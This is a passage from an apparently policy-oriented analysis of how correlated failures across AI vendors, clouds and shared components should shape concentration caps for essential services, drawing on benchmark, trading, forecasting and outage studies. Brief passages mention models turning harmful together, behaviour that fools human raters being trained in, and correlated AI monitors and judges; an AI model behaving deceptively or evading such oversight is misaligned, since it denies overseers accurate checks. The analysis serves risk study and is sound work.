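Random guessing is a weak standard of comparison, though. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and two models could choose the same one without having anything else in common. A mistake in the answer key would also make two good models seem to share an error when both were right.

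Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for how accurate the models are. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions, so a high rate of agreement proves little. The measure takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could be:

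similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With four possible answers to each question, these two models would agree about 81.3 per cent of the time by chance. If they agreed on 88 per cent of questions, their similarity would be about 0.36, where zero means they agree no more than independent models would and one means they always agree. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

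Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was stronger in models with extra training to follow instructions. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, and it does not establish why the mistakes become more alike.

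Both teams found a related problem when one model grades another's work. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A hospital that used one vendor's model to check another's would therefore miss some of the errors that the two models share.

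### Trading and forecasting

Running infrastructure involves repeated decisions under uncertainty, which quizzes do not test. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They compared the models' trades after removing the part that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value.

The leftover behaviour was more alike in pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Having the same vendor made no significant difference. Mixing more models reduced the random variation in their average behaviour, but never below about half that of a single model. Nagaraj and Lee calculated a similar floor for agents with a common shock.

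The finding about vendors is weaker than it looks. The seven models came from four companies, so only about three of the 21 pairs could have had a vendor in common, and a study this small could easily miss a real effect. The leftover behaviour includes reasonable responses to market trends as well as mistakes.

Ross and colleagues then built a simulated market. Prices followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The result reversed when every trader received the same false commentary, claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. The average pricing error in a market with only AI traders then reached five to seven times the level in a market of random traders.

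In this case the common cause was false information, and different models reading the same reports might all have made the same mistake. Ross and colleagues expect that they would, but each of their simulated markets used only one family of models. A power grid could face the same problem if a false weather forecast or a faulty sensor feed reached every vendor's model at once.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events of the kind people bet on in prediction contests, such as elections or economic changes. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The outcomes were already known, and some models may have seen them in training, but the correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed the questions where this seemed likely.

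The correlation is hard to interpret because of how Spiro measured errors. Spiro subtracted the outcome from the forecast, counting the outcome as one if the event happened and zero if it did not. All three models faced the same outcomes, so their errors would tend to move together even if their reasoning was unrelated. If several forecasters gave every event a probability close to 50 per cent, with slight differences between them, their errors would be almost perfectly correlated. Part of the 0.77 correlation therefore reflects events that were hard for anyone to predict.

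Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced human forecasters, and found none after allowing for the fact that both tend to move towards the truth. The study had too few questions to rule out a small effect. People's biases across five subject areas already resembled the models' biases before ChatGPT was launched, perhaps because the models learned them from human writing. Five areas are too few to prove much, but the result gives a reason to test whether a human fallback would avoid a model's mistakes.

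### Evidence that models differ

In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested two opposing concerns, that AI models are too similar and that equally accurate models disagree so much that a person's outcome depends on which one a bank or employer uses. They ran 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of each prompt. The results fell between the two, as the models were similar but rarely all rejected the same person.

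In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each chose a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 per cent of applicants received no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if each employer had ranked applicants at random. But employers with good judgement would also reject many of the same weak applicants, so not all of these rejections were mistakes.

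Gorecki and Hardt also found that rewording the prompt made a single model's predictions somewhat more varied. Two operators that rent the same model but prompt it differently might therefore make slightly different decisions. But in the programming tests by Nogueira and colleagues, changing the prompt barely reduced the overlap in failures. A regulator should not treat different prompts as a substitute for different models.

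*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a more serious challenge to the benchmark studies, which is that models can fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose that one case in ten is hard, and that two models each fail on half of the hard cases, independently of each other, and on none of the easy ones. Each model fails 5 per cent of the time, so if their failures were independent across all cases, both would fail in 0.25 per cent of them. Instead, both fail in 2.5 per cent, ten times as often.

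Jo and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard data with a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how tempting each wrong answer is. Most of the correlations between models shrank, and some became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had found that difficulty explained little of the trend in their own data, so the two teams disagree about how much question difficulty matters.

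The correction can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost unrelated, because the method treated any question they all missed as hard. Their similarity reappeared once the comparison included models from other companies, some of which could answer those questions. In the Hugging Face data, models with a common origin still formed clusters after the correction. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough correction can explain away any pattern of agreement.

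A joint failure matters to a regulator setting a cap even if the models failed because the case was hard, not because they share a flaw. Knight and Leveson wrote in 1986 that it does not matter in operation why programs fail on the same input. If a storm is so unusual that every model mishandles it, the power goes off everywhere. The cause does affect the remedy. A country can avoid a flaw common to two models by choosing a third, but a problem that is hard for every model requires a fallback that does not use AI.

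The evidence is also mixed on whether more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim et al., Goel et al. and Ross et al. found that stronger models were more alike, while Nogueira et al. found that stronger models' failures were less alike because they avoided simple errors common among weaker ones. Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Two strong models might rarely fail on the same problem but give the same wrong answer when they do. None of these studies tested the best models on sale in late 2026, so the trend may have changed.

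Better models may fail together less often even if they are more alike. Suppose that a model's yearly chance of failure falls from 3 to 1 per cent, while the fraction of failures that are shared doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. The yearly chance of a shared failure then falls from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The country is safer, although adding another vendor protects it less than before.

### Shared weaknesses in safety training

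Christiano feared that models from different developers might turn harmful at the same time because similar training had given them similar tendencies. Benchmarks do not test for this. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended would fail in the same circumstances. This matters because AI companies increasingly rely on several imperfect safeguards at once, which protects no better than using one if the safeguards always fail together.

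One of the techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Another has two models debate in front of a human judge. A third changes a model's internal representations of ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai check each technique against seven conditions that could make it fail. One is that safety measures reduce performance so much that companies skip them. Another is that a model's capability suddenly jumps beyond the level at which the technique works.

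The paper tentatively concludes that the techniques share many weaknesses but also differ in important ways. It recommends giving priority to techniques that fail in different circumstances from the rest, sometimes even over more reliable ones that don't. The analysis is theoretical and compares techniques, whereas a cap concerns vendors. But many companies now use human feedback as a standard part of training. If a kind of bad behaviour reliably fooled human raters, several vendors could train it into their models without noticing, and dividing the work among them would offer little protection.

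### From shared mistakes to the shared fraction

None of these studies measures the shared fraction. The 60 per cent that Kim and colleagues report is the easiest figure to misread, because it covers only the questions that both models get wrong and doesn't show how many of those there are. Suppose two models each get 100 questions wrong out of 1,000. They will both be wrong on about ten questions if their errors are independent, and on 100 if their errors overlap completely. In either case, they could choose the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of the questions they both get wrong.

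Two models can also fail together without making the same mistake. If one vendor's model cuts off the north of a country and another's overloads the south, both have failed, even though a benchmark would record a disagreement.

A benchmark also gives every model the same questions, whereas hospitals treat different patients at different times. If two hospitals' models misjudge the same rare illness, the errors may occur months apart, and a doctor may catch them. The hospitals would fail at the same time only if one event, such as an epidemic or an attack, confronted many models with the same problem at once and the staff could not cope.

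Because the shared fraction also covers failures such as outages, a regulator would have to estimate it for each type of failure and combine the results. For example, if 70 per cent of serious failures were outages, of which 5 per cent were shared, and the other 30 per cent were errors of judgement, of which 40 per cent were shared, the overall shared fraction would be 15.5 per cent. In the earlier example with two vendors, the Kelly criterion begins to limit the total AI share when the shared fraction is at about that level.

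The regulator could measure shared failures most directly from a record of each vendor's serious failures. It would count how many of one vendor's failures coincided with a failure at another, and subtract the overlap expected by chance. If each vendor had a 3 per cent chance of failing in a given year, a shared fraction of 10 per cent would mean that in about 12 per cent of the years when one vendor failed, the other did too.

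The regulator would need to do this for each vendor separately. In Knight and Leveson's data, the program from California failed every time the one from Virginia did, and 613 other times as well. The Virginia program therefore shared all of its failures with the California program, which shared only 35 per cent of its own. The formulas for identical vendors use the same shared fraction for both, so they would misrepresent such a pair.

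In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a different measure for a model that writes code and a model that checks it. The measure is the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if the two failed independently. A regulator could apply the same ratio to two vendors, but would have to convert it into a shared fraction before using it to set a cap. If two vendors fail together ten times as often as expected by chance, the shared fraction is about 28 per cent when each fails in 3 per cent of years, but about 1 per cent when each fails in 0.1 per cent of years.

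Real failures are too rare to provide this record quickly. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail.

A regulator could learn more by putting each vendor's whole system, including the human staff and the fallback, through the same simulated storms, cyberattacks and false sensor readings. It would count a failure only when an essential service stops. Suppose that in 200 such drills one vendor fails 40 times, another fails 30 times, and both fail in 12. Shared failures then make up 30 per cent of the first vendor's failures and 40 per cent of the second's, assuming the emergencies are equally common and would strike both vendors at once. The regulator doesn't need to subtract the overlap due to chance here,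 because a real storm would hit both vendors anyway.

The drills would have to include emergencies that the vendors had not seen, since a vendor could otherwise train its model to pass them. They would also need to be repeated after each major update, because two models that failed different drills last year may fail the same ones after both vendors train on the same new data.

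## What a cap should count as one exposure

Simulated emergencies can show which vendors fail together, but a regulator also has to decide in advance what to count under a cap. Models or vendors that can fail from one cause count together as an exposure group. The regulator also needs to specify what the cap is a percentage of, because a group might run on 1 per cent of a country's computers but support 30 per cent of its essential services.

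### Possible exposure groups

| Exposure group | A failure that could strike all of it |
|---|---|
| Model version | A fault in one release, or a decision to retire it |
| Model family | A weakness that models inherit from a common ancestor |
| Vendor | A broken login system, a bankruptcy, or an order to stop serving a country |
| Cloud host | A fault in the software that manages its data centres |
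| Chip or software library | A bad driver update, or a security flaw in code that everyone runs |

A model version is the narrowest of these groups, but even its users do not always lose it together. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it made a business decision to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, although the model still worked. It restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, after many users complained. Companies that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface never lost it. A cap on versions alone would also be easy to meet without reducing the risk, since a vendor could sell two slightly different releases.

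A model family includes a model and its descendants. Some descendants are fine-tuned, meaning a company has trained the original further for a particular job. Others are distilled, meaning a company has trained a new model to imitate the original's answers. A hospital might rent a fine-tuned model from a medical software firm while the local grid operator rents the original from its developer. The vendors are different, but an attack that works on one model may work on the other.

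It can be hard to tell which models belong to the same family. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that nearly always made the same mistakes, though there was no published connection between them. Further training can also remove a weakness that a model inherited, and counting the whole family as one exposure then overstates the risk. A regulator could require vendors to disclose which model theirs was built from, then test whether attacks that work on the original also work on each model derived from it.

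Systems are easiest to group by vendor, because the vendor's name is on the contract. Counting by vendor covers most outages, bad updates and withdrawals. It misses weaknesses in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because dozens of companies may offer the same model. It also misses failures at cloud companies that host several vendors.

The widest groups, systems that share chips or software libraries, may include almost every AI system in the country, so capping them would amount to capping AI as a whole. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether one event could stop all those systems. Installed chips keep working if their maker goes bankrupt, but a faulty driver update could disable them within hours.

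Even a flaw in a very widely shared component may do little harm. Suppose 70 per cent of a country's websites use one programming language, and researchers find a critical flaw in it. If website owners install a fix before attackers learn to exploit the flaw, it does no damage. A strict cap would still have required many of these owners to rewrite their websites in another language. The share of systems that use a component limits how much damage one flaw could do directly, but it is a poor guide to how likely that damage is.

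A bad update can reach less of a sector than the vendor's share suggests. If a vendor with a 30 per cent share sends each update to a tenth of its customers on the first day, and someone catches the fault that day, the update reaches about 3 per cent of the sector. A regulator could therefore allow a larger share to a vendor that releases updates in stages. Staging does nothing against an outage, and little against a flaw that stays hidden until every customer has the update.

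*The AI resilience challenge*, a November 2026 report from Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, separates two ways losses can spread. Concentration means that many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, while correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because their data, design or decision logic is similar, even if they have different providers (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). A regulator can find concentration in contracts and technical records, but has to test the models to look for correlation.

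The report gives no figures that could help set a cap. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the report does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, who know a great deal about linked losses but work for a company that sells insurance against them.

### Three vendors and one cloud

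One service can belong to several exposure groups at once, and each group needs its own check. Suppose vendors A, B and C run 30, 30 and 20 per cent of a sector, and the remaining 20 per cent works without AI. Suppose also that the sector can survive a loss of 21 per cent, and that a common shock destroys 60 per cent of the exposed value. The survival limit is then 0.21/0.6, or 35 per cent, and each vendor is below it.

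But two of the vendors rent their computers from the same cloud company. The table shows what happens if that cloud fails and does the same damage to everything it hosts.

| Exposure group | Share of the sector | Loss if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 30% | 18% |
| Vendor B | 30% | 18% |
| Vendor C | 20% | 12% |
| Cloud, if it hosts A and B | 60% | 36% |
| Cloud, if it hosts C and either A or B | 50% | 30% |
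| Software library that all three use | 80% | 48% |

Every vendor meets the 35 per cent cap, but the sector cannot survive a failure of the cloud in either case. If the three vendors used three unrelated clouds, no cloud would carry more than 30 per cent.

Different groups can have different caps, because their failures do different amounts of damage. The survival limit is d/a, and the loss fraction a may be much lower for a cloud outage than for a model that sends false commands to a power station. The failure of a cloud with a 60 per cent share is survivable if it destroys no more than 35 per cent of the exposed value, and an outage of a few hours would destroy far less. The shared cloud threatens survival if the failure lasts for months, permanently deletes data, or lets an attacker control the models.

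A vendor could also keep its model ready on a second cloud. If it can switch before any essential service stops, it no longer depends on the first cloud, and the regulator can leave it out of that group. But when a large cloud fails, all its customers may try to move at once. If vendors A and B planned to use the same spare computers, and there were only enough for one, the cloud's failure would still stop 30 per cent of the sector.

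### Weighting by importance

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million devices, which Microsoft estimated was under 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Airlines still cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, because the organisations that buy expensive security software tend to be the ones that run essential services. Cueto notes that the incident had no direct connection with AI, but it shows why a cap that counts computers would not work. CrowdStrike would have passed a cap of 35 per cent, or even 2 per cent.

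A regulator could instead weight each service by the harm that stopping it for a set time would cause. The ranking of services would depend on the time chosen, because stopping an intensive care unit causes serious harm within minutes, while stopping a payroll system may cause none for a week and then a great deal on payday. The regulator could set separate weights for an hour, a day and a week, and require each group to stay below the cap on all three.

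Adding up the weights of individual services can still mislead, because services can often take over each other's work. Suppose a city has three hospitals that each treat 100 patients a day and could treat 150 in an emergency. If one closes, the other two can take all its patients. If two close, the third can take only 50 of their 200 patients, so 150 go untreated, half of the city's total. A simple sum would count the second case as only twice as bad as the first, even though the first leaves nobody untreated. The regulator therefore has to weight a group of services by what would stop if all of them failed together.

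The denominator of a vendor's share should include services that do not use AI. If AI runs 30 per cent of a sector and one vendor provides two-thirds of that AI, the vendor has 67 per cent of the AI market but a deployment share of only 20 per cent. A cap based on the AI market would also penalise early adopters, since the first hospital to use AI would give its vendor 100 per cent of the market.

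A harder choice is whether the total should cover one sector or the whole country. Suppose a country has four equally important sectors and a national cap of 25 per cent. One vendor could run every hospital if it ran nothing else. A 25 per cent cap in each sector would prevent this, but the vendor could still run a quarter of each sector, and its failure would hit all four at once.

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns in a white paper that flaws in widely used AI systems may cause linked losses across sectors and regions, whereas natural disasters have clearer boundaries in place and time, according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. After a flood, hospitals can borrow staff and equipment from dry areas. But if power, transport and communications had each lost a quarter of their capacity as well, hospitals might not survive a loss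 they could otherwise manage. A regulator who sets caps by sector should therefore use a lower d for vendors that work in many sectors.

### What the outage records show

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six days of serious disruption between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). The figures come from Ookla, the company behind the outage tracker Downdetector, which analysed 3.72 million problem reports from American users over 471 days. Ookla counted a day as a serious disruption if a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports.

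Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days. The way Ookla measured disruption may partly explain this. Hardly anyone reported problems with Claude in early 2025, which lowered its median for the whole period and made the threshold easier to reach once it had more users. ChatGPT accounted for only two of the 51 days, although it had four of the five largest daily totals in the data set, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025.

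To form groups, a regulator would need to know how many disruptions coincided, which these totals do not show. Some would coincide by chance even if the two services had nothing in common. Claude had trouble on 39 of the quarter's 90 days, so about three of Gemini's seven bad days should have fallen on the same dates by chance alone. User reports also measure annoyance, and a day when many people could not write emails with AI may have had no effect on a hospital.

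Ookla also identified two cloud failures that affected AI users. One began in a database service at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025, and the other in Microsoft Azure's system for directing internet traffic nine days later. Both failures support counting each cloud host as its own exposure group.

The failures of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026 are harder to classify. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Claude's errors began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30. OpenAI's routing error started more than an hour later, at 14:43, according to Xinhua, and all three services had problems for about half an hour. Users also complained about Gemini, but Google had not acknowledged any fault. Amazon, Microsoft and the internet company Cloudflare reported no major incident at the time.

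A common cause is more plausible for Claude and Grok than for ChatGPT, because those two began to fail within minutes of each other. Anthropic was already renting the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX, Grok's owner, for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Colossus 1 is in Memphis, where SpaceXAI reported its outage that day. But Anthropic named no outside provider when it explained its outage, and nobody has confirmed that the two failures were connected. A cautious regulator could count Claude and Grok as one exposure for outages until the companies explained what had failed, and still count them separately for errors of judgement.

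### Suppliers' suppliers and a register of dependencies

Few customers would guess that Claude might depend on a data centre owned by the maker of a rival model. Such dependence can be even harder to see when a customer does not buy the model directly. A hospital might buy scheduling software from one company and a patient chatbot from another. Both products could run on the same model and the same cloud, even if the hospital's contracts mention neither the model nor the cloud. Zurich and the University of St. Gallen recommend that organisations trace their use of AI beyond their direct suppliers, but a hospital has little power to make its supplier's supplier answer questions.

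A regulator could collect the answers in a register. For each essential service, it would need to record:

- the harm if the service stopped for an hour, a day or a week
- the model and version it uses, and the model from which that one descends
- the companies that host the model, and the data centres they use
- the login systems, security certificates and software libraries without which it would stop
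- who can change the model or cut off access, and how quickly an update arrives
- the fallback, everything the fallback depends on, and the date of its last test

Each entry in the register has to distinguish what a service needs from what it uses but can do without. Suppose a payment system needs model A and either of two clouds. It stops if model A fails, but not if one cloud does. But if both clouds check passwords through the same login company, a failure at that company also stops the payment system. With this information, the regulator can remove one component at a time from the register and add up the importance of everything that would stop, much as bank regulators add up loans to borrowers who could fail together. Any component whose share exceeds its cap marks an exposure group that needs attention.

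The register would work only if everyone named components the same way. If some operators list a cloud provider by its brand and others by its parent company, one company with a 60 per cent share could look like two with 30 per cent each. Vendors would have to report their own suppliers directly to the regulator, and report again whenever they moved a model to another data centre. The regulator would also have to guard the register, because an attacker who obtained it would know which component to attack to do the most damage.

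Even a complete register would record only concentration. Insurers might help find correlation, because they see losses at many companies that do not talk to each other. Cueto reports Zurich's view that patterns could emerge through claims, complaints, regulatory action and lawsuits at otherwise separate organisations. Asia Insurance Review reports that Lockton Re, another reinsurance broker, and the AI insurance firm Armilla want underwriters to check how many of their customers depend on the same models. If claims arrived in the same month from hospitals with different vendors, a regulator would have reason to test those vendors' models together. But this evidence would come too late to prevent the first losses, and it would not reveal any weakness that had not yet caused a claim.

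## Estimating the chance of a failure that has not happened yet

Insurers have no claims from the worst kind of AI failure, because no AI model has yet stopped a large part of a country's essential services. The Kelly formula still requires a yearly probability (p) of such a failure, and the best share depends heavily on p. In the base example, the best share is 97 per cent if p is 2 per cent and zero if p is 5 per cent.

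### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model has run for n years without a common shock. If each year carries the same independent chance p of a shock, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, a statistician rules out any value of p that would have made the clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value left solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the upper limit is

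p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean years | Upper limit on p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 98 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For long records the limit is close to 3/n, which doctors call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. If p were below one in 3,000 a year, the 30-year chance of ruin would stay below 1 per cent, but showing that p is that low would take about 9,000 years without an event.

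The upper limit is the highest value of p consistent with the record, and the true value is probably lower. One common estimate, which appears in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), adds half a failure to the count and one year to the record. After three years without a failure, it puts p at 12.5 per cent, which makes the best share zero. After 30 years without a failure, it puts p at 1.6 per cent, which makes full deployment best. That change is reasonable only if the model and its operating conditions have stayed the same for 30 years.

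### Copies and replacements

A vendor might object that a million copies of its model accumulate a million years of operation every year, which is right for faults that affect one copy at a time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. A million copies run for a combined 5,000 years in less than two days, so such faults should appear quickly in a widely used model.

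A common shock is different because it hits every copy at once. If all the copies depend on one security certificate, a year in which it does not expire counts as one observation, however many copies were running. Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar limit for AI monitors that watch other agents. If the errors of every pair of monitors have a correlation of r, no number of monitors can provide more information than 1/r independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, for example, a million monitors provide no more information than ten independent ones.

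Successive years may not be independent either. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that assuming independence can make reliability assessments "extremely optimistic", because software with a high failure probability may still be very likely to pass a long series of tests. A grid model that has run through ten mild winters in a row may have had closer to one independent test than ten.

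Replacing the model also discards part of the record. Even a small repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain full confidence except to run the repaired software for a long time without failure. A new AI model changes far more than a repair does. If the vendor replaces the model every six months, each version builds up at most a six-month record, and the upper limit on the chance of a failure within a year is then 99.75 per cent.

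The vendor's data centres, login system and procedure for releasing updates usually outlast any one model, so their record is still useful when the model changes. A regulator could therefore estimate the chance of an outage from several years of data while treating the chance of a hidden flaw in the model as almost unknown. Old evidence also becomes less useful when a model is given new work. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system varies greatly from one site to another, so a regulator can learn little about how a model would run a power grid from its years of drafting emails.

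### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose the regulator knows only that p is either 2 or 4 per cent. The table gives the growth rate in the base example for the best share if p is 2 per cent, the best share if p is 4 per cent, and a share between the two.

| Share | Growth rate if p = 2% | Growth rate if p = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1.07% | −0.73% |
| 62% | 0.87% | −0.09% |
| 27% | 0.43% | 0.07% |

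If a regulator sets the cap for a 2 per cent chance of failure when the true chance is 4 per cent, the sector grows about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than it would under the right cap. If the regulator assumes 4 per cent and the true chance is 2 per cent, growth is about 0.6 points lower. Over 30 years with the average number of failures, the first mistake leaves the sector 20 per cent smaller, when the right cap would have let it grow by 2 per cent. With the second mistake, the sector grows by 14 per cent instead of 38 per cent.

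The middle share lowers the growth rate by no more than 0.2 points, whichever value of p is correct. It is also the best choice if the two values are equally likely, because the growth rate is a weighted average of two logarithms with p as one of the weights. A regulator who is unsure of p should therefore use its average, 3 per cent, in the formula. Uncertainty about p is not in itself a growth-related reason to go below 62 per cent.

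*Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) shows how a wrong estimate of the payoff can have the same effect. In one example, a share is equally likely to rise by half or fall by a third, and the Kelly investor should put 20 per cent of the portfolio into it. An investor who believes the price will either triple or fall by two-thirds puts in 46 per cent, and that portfolio grows slightly more slowly than one holding only bonds.

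The case for caution is much stronger when a failure could cause ruin. If the sector can survive a loss of 20 per cent, it recovers from a failure at a share of 27 per cent, in which it loses 16 per cent. At a share of 97 per cent, the first failure destroys 58 per cent and ruins the sector. The chance of such a failure within 30 years is 45 per cent if p is 2 per cent and 71 per cent if p is 4 per cent. A regulator who sets the cap too low can raise it the next year, but lowering a cap after a ruinous failure is too late.

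### A widely used model as a target

The calculations so far use the same p at every share. Nagaraj and Lee explain why an attacker would make p rise with the share. Their attacker chooses between an isolated target and the model that many agents use. Attacking the shared model costs more and carries a higher risk of punishment, but it does more harm the more agents use the model.

Suppose harming one agent is worth 1 unit to the attacker. An attack on the shared model costs 500 units, plus an expected 300 in punishment. An attack on an isolated target costs 5 and is worth 10, for a profit of 5. The shared model becomes the better target once more than 805 agents use it. A hostile state that expected no punishment and valued all harm ten times as highly would switch to the shared model at 60 agents.

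Nagaraj and Lee then let the attacker decide how much effort to put into attacking the shared model. If each increase in the chance of success is harder to achieve than the last, the attacker's best effort is proportional to the number of agents. The average loss in the worst cases then keeps rising as agents join, whereas it levels off if there are only accidents.

In the base example, suppose p is 1 per cent from accidents plus 3 per cent times the share from attacks:

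p(f) = 1% + 3% × f

Raising the share now has an extra cost, because it makes a failure more likely for all the services that already use the model. Setting the slope of the growth rate to zero gives

(1 − p)b/(1 + bf) = pa/(1 − af) + 0.03 ln[(1 + bf)/(1 − af)]

The last term is the extra cost. If the yearly gain is 3 per cent and the loss fraction is 60 per cent, the best share is about 45 per cent and the growth rate is 0.57 per cent.

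A regulator who assumed that p stayed at 2.5 per cent, its value when the share is one half, would choose a share of 79 per cent. At that share p is about 3.4 per cent, and growth falls to 0.09 per cent. Measuring p repeatedly and recalculating the cap each time would bring the share down to 64 per cent, where the measured p is 2.9 per cent and the ordinary Kelly formula gives the same share again. That is still too high, because the formula does not account for the increase in p caused by raising the share.

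A larger share could also lower the chance of failure. A vendor with many customers can afford better security, so an attack becomes worthwhile only at a higher number of agents, and its customers find everyday faults sooner. Nobody has measured how an AI model's failure probability changes with its share. A regulator could assume that the chance of attack rises with the share unless the vendor shows that its security has kept pace.

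### Ways to get a number

The simplest method is to ask experts, but the result depends on how the regulator combines their answers. Suppose one expert puts p at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent. The ordinary average is about 5 per cent, which makes the best share zero. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1 per cent, which makes full deployment best. Kelly's rule calls for the ordinary average, so the most pessimistic experts have the most influence on the cap.

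Near misses provide more data than disasters do, but the regulator has to guess what fraction of them would become full failures, because none has yet. If a sector has 12 near misses a year and one in 400 would normally become a full failure, p, the annual chance of a full failure, is 3 per cent. If the true figure is one in 300, p is 4 per cent and the best share falls from 62 to 27 per cent.

Past incidents are also a biased guide to the danger from attackers. Nagaraj and Lee argue that most attackers want money and choose poorly defended targets, so the record consists mainly of attacks of that kind. It provides little evidence about the rare attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible, and a longer record of the same kind would not correct the bias.

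Engineers can instead use a fault tree, which breaks a failure into steps that are common enough to study. Suppose a vendor prepares a seriously faulty update in 20 per cent of years, its tests miss 30 per cent of such faults, and half of those missed reach every customer before anyone stops them. Multiplying these figures gives a p of 3 per cent. But a fault subtle enough to pass the tests may also be harder to notice afterwards. If 80 per cent of the missed faults reach every customer, p is 4.8 per cent and the best share is zero. The tree also leaves out any failure that nobody thought of.

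Another method looks for the least favourable conclusion that the evidence allows. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe a version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the method finds the most pessimistic result consistent with them. Suppose a regulator is 90 per cent confident, before the model enters service, that p is no more than 1 per cent, and wants to know whether it is below 3 per cent. The least favourable case puts the 90 per cent at exactly 1 per cent and the other 10 per cent just above 3 per cent. If the years are independent, the regulator's confidence after n clean years is at least

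0.9 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.97ⁿ)

Three years without a failure raise the regulator's confidence only from 90 to 90.5 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes 37 years. That is much sooner than the 98 years it would take using the record alone, but most of the confidence comes from the regulator's initial belief. A regulator who started at 50 per cent would need about 145 years.

Salako and Zhao conclude that testing is futile unless the assessor is confident enough at the start. If test outcomes may be correlated, a long run without failures can eventually lower confidence. In some cases a perfect record is less reassuring than one with a few failures, probably because it may mean only that conditions were never difficult. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the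 chance that software will keep running without failure, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know.

Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining testing, models of a system's structure and engineering judgement would help to prove that software was extremely reliable, but would not be enough for the strictest requirements, such as the limit for airliners of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A p of one in 3,000 a year is about 40 times less strict, but a few years of operation would still be far too short to show it.

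Nagaraj and Lee prefer regulator-imposed stress scenarios to ones based on past incidents. Assuming that the shared model has failed helps to estimate how much a failure would destroy, but it gives no value for p.

### Weitzman and Nordhaus on unknown tails

Economists had a similar debate about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that we cannot learn from any finite amount of experience how likely the most extreme outcomes are, and that we should consider them more likely because of this ignorance.

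Suppose losses follow a bell curve. If we know how wide the curve is, a result five standard deviations below average has a chance of about one in 3.5 million. If we have to estimate the width from ten observations, the true curve may be wider than our estimate. Averaging over all the possible widths combines these thin-tailed bell curves into a heavy-tailed distribution and raises the chance to roughly one in 3,000.

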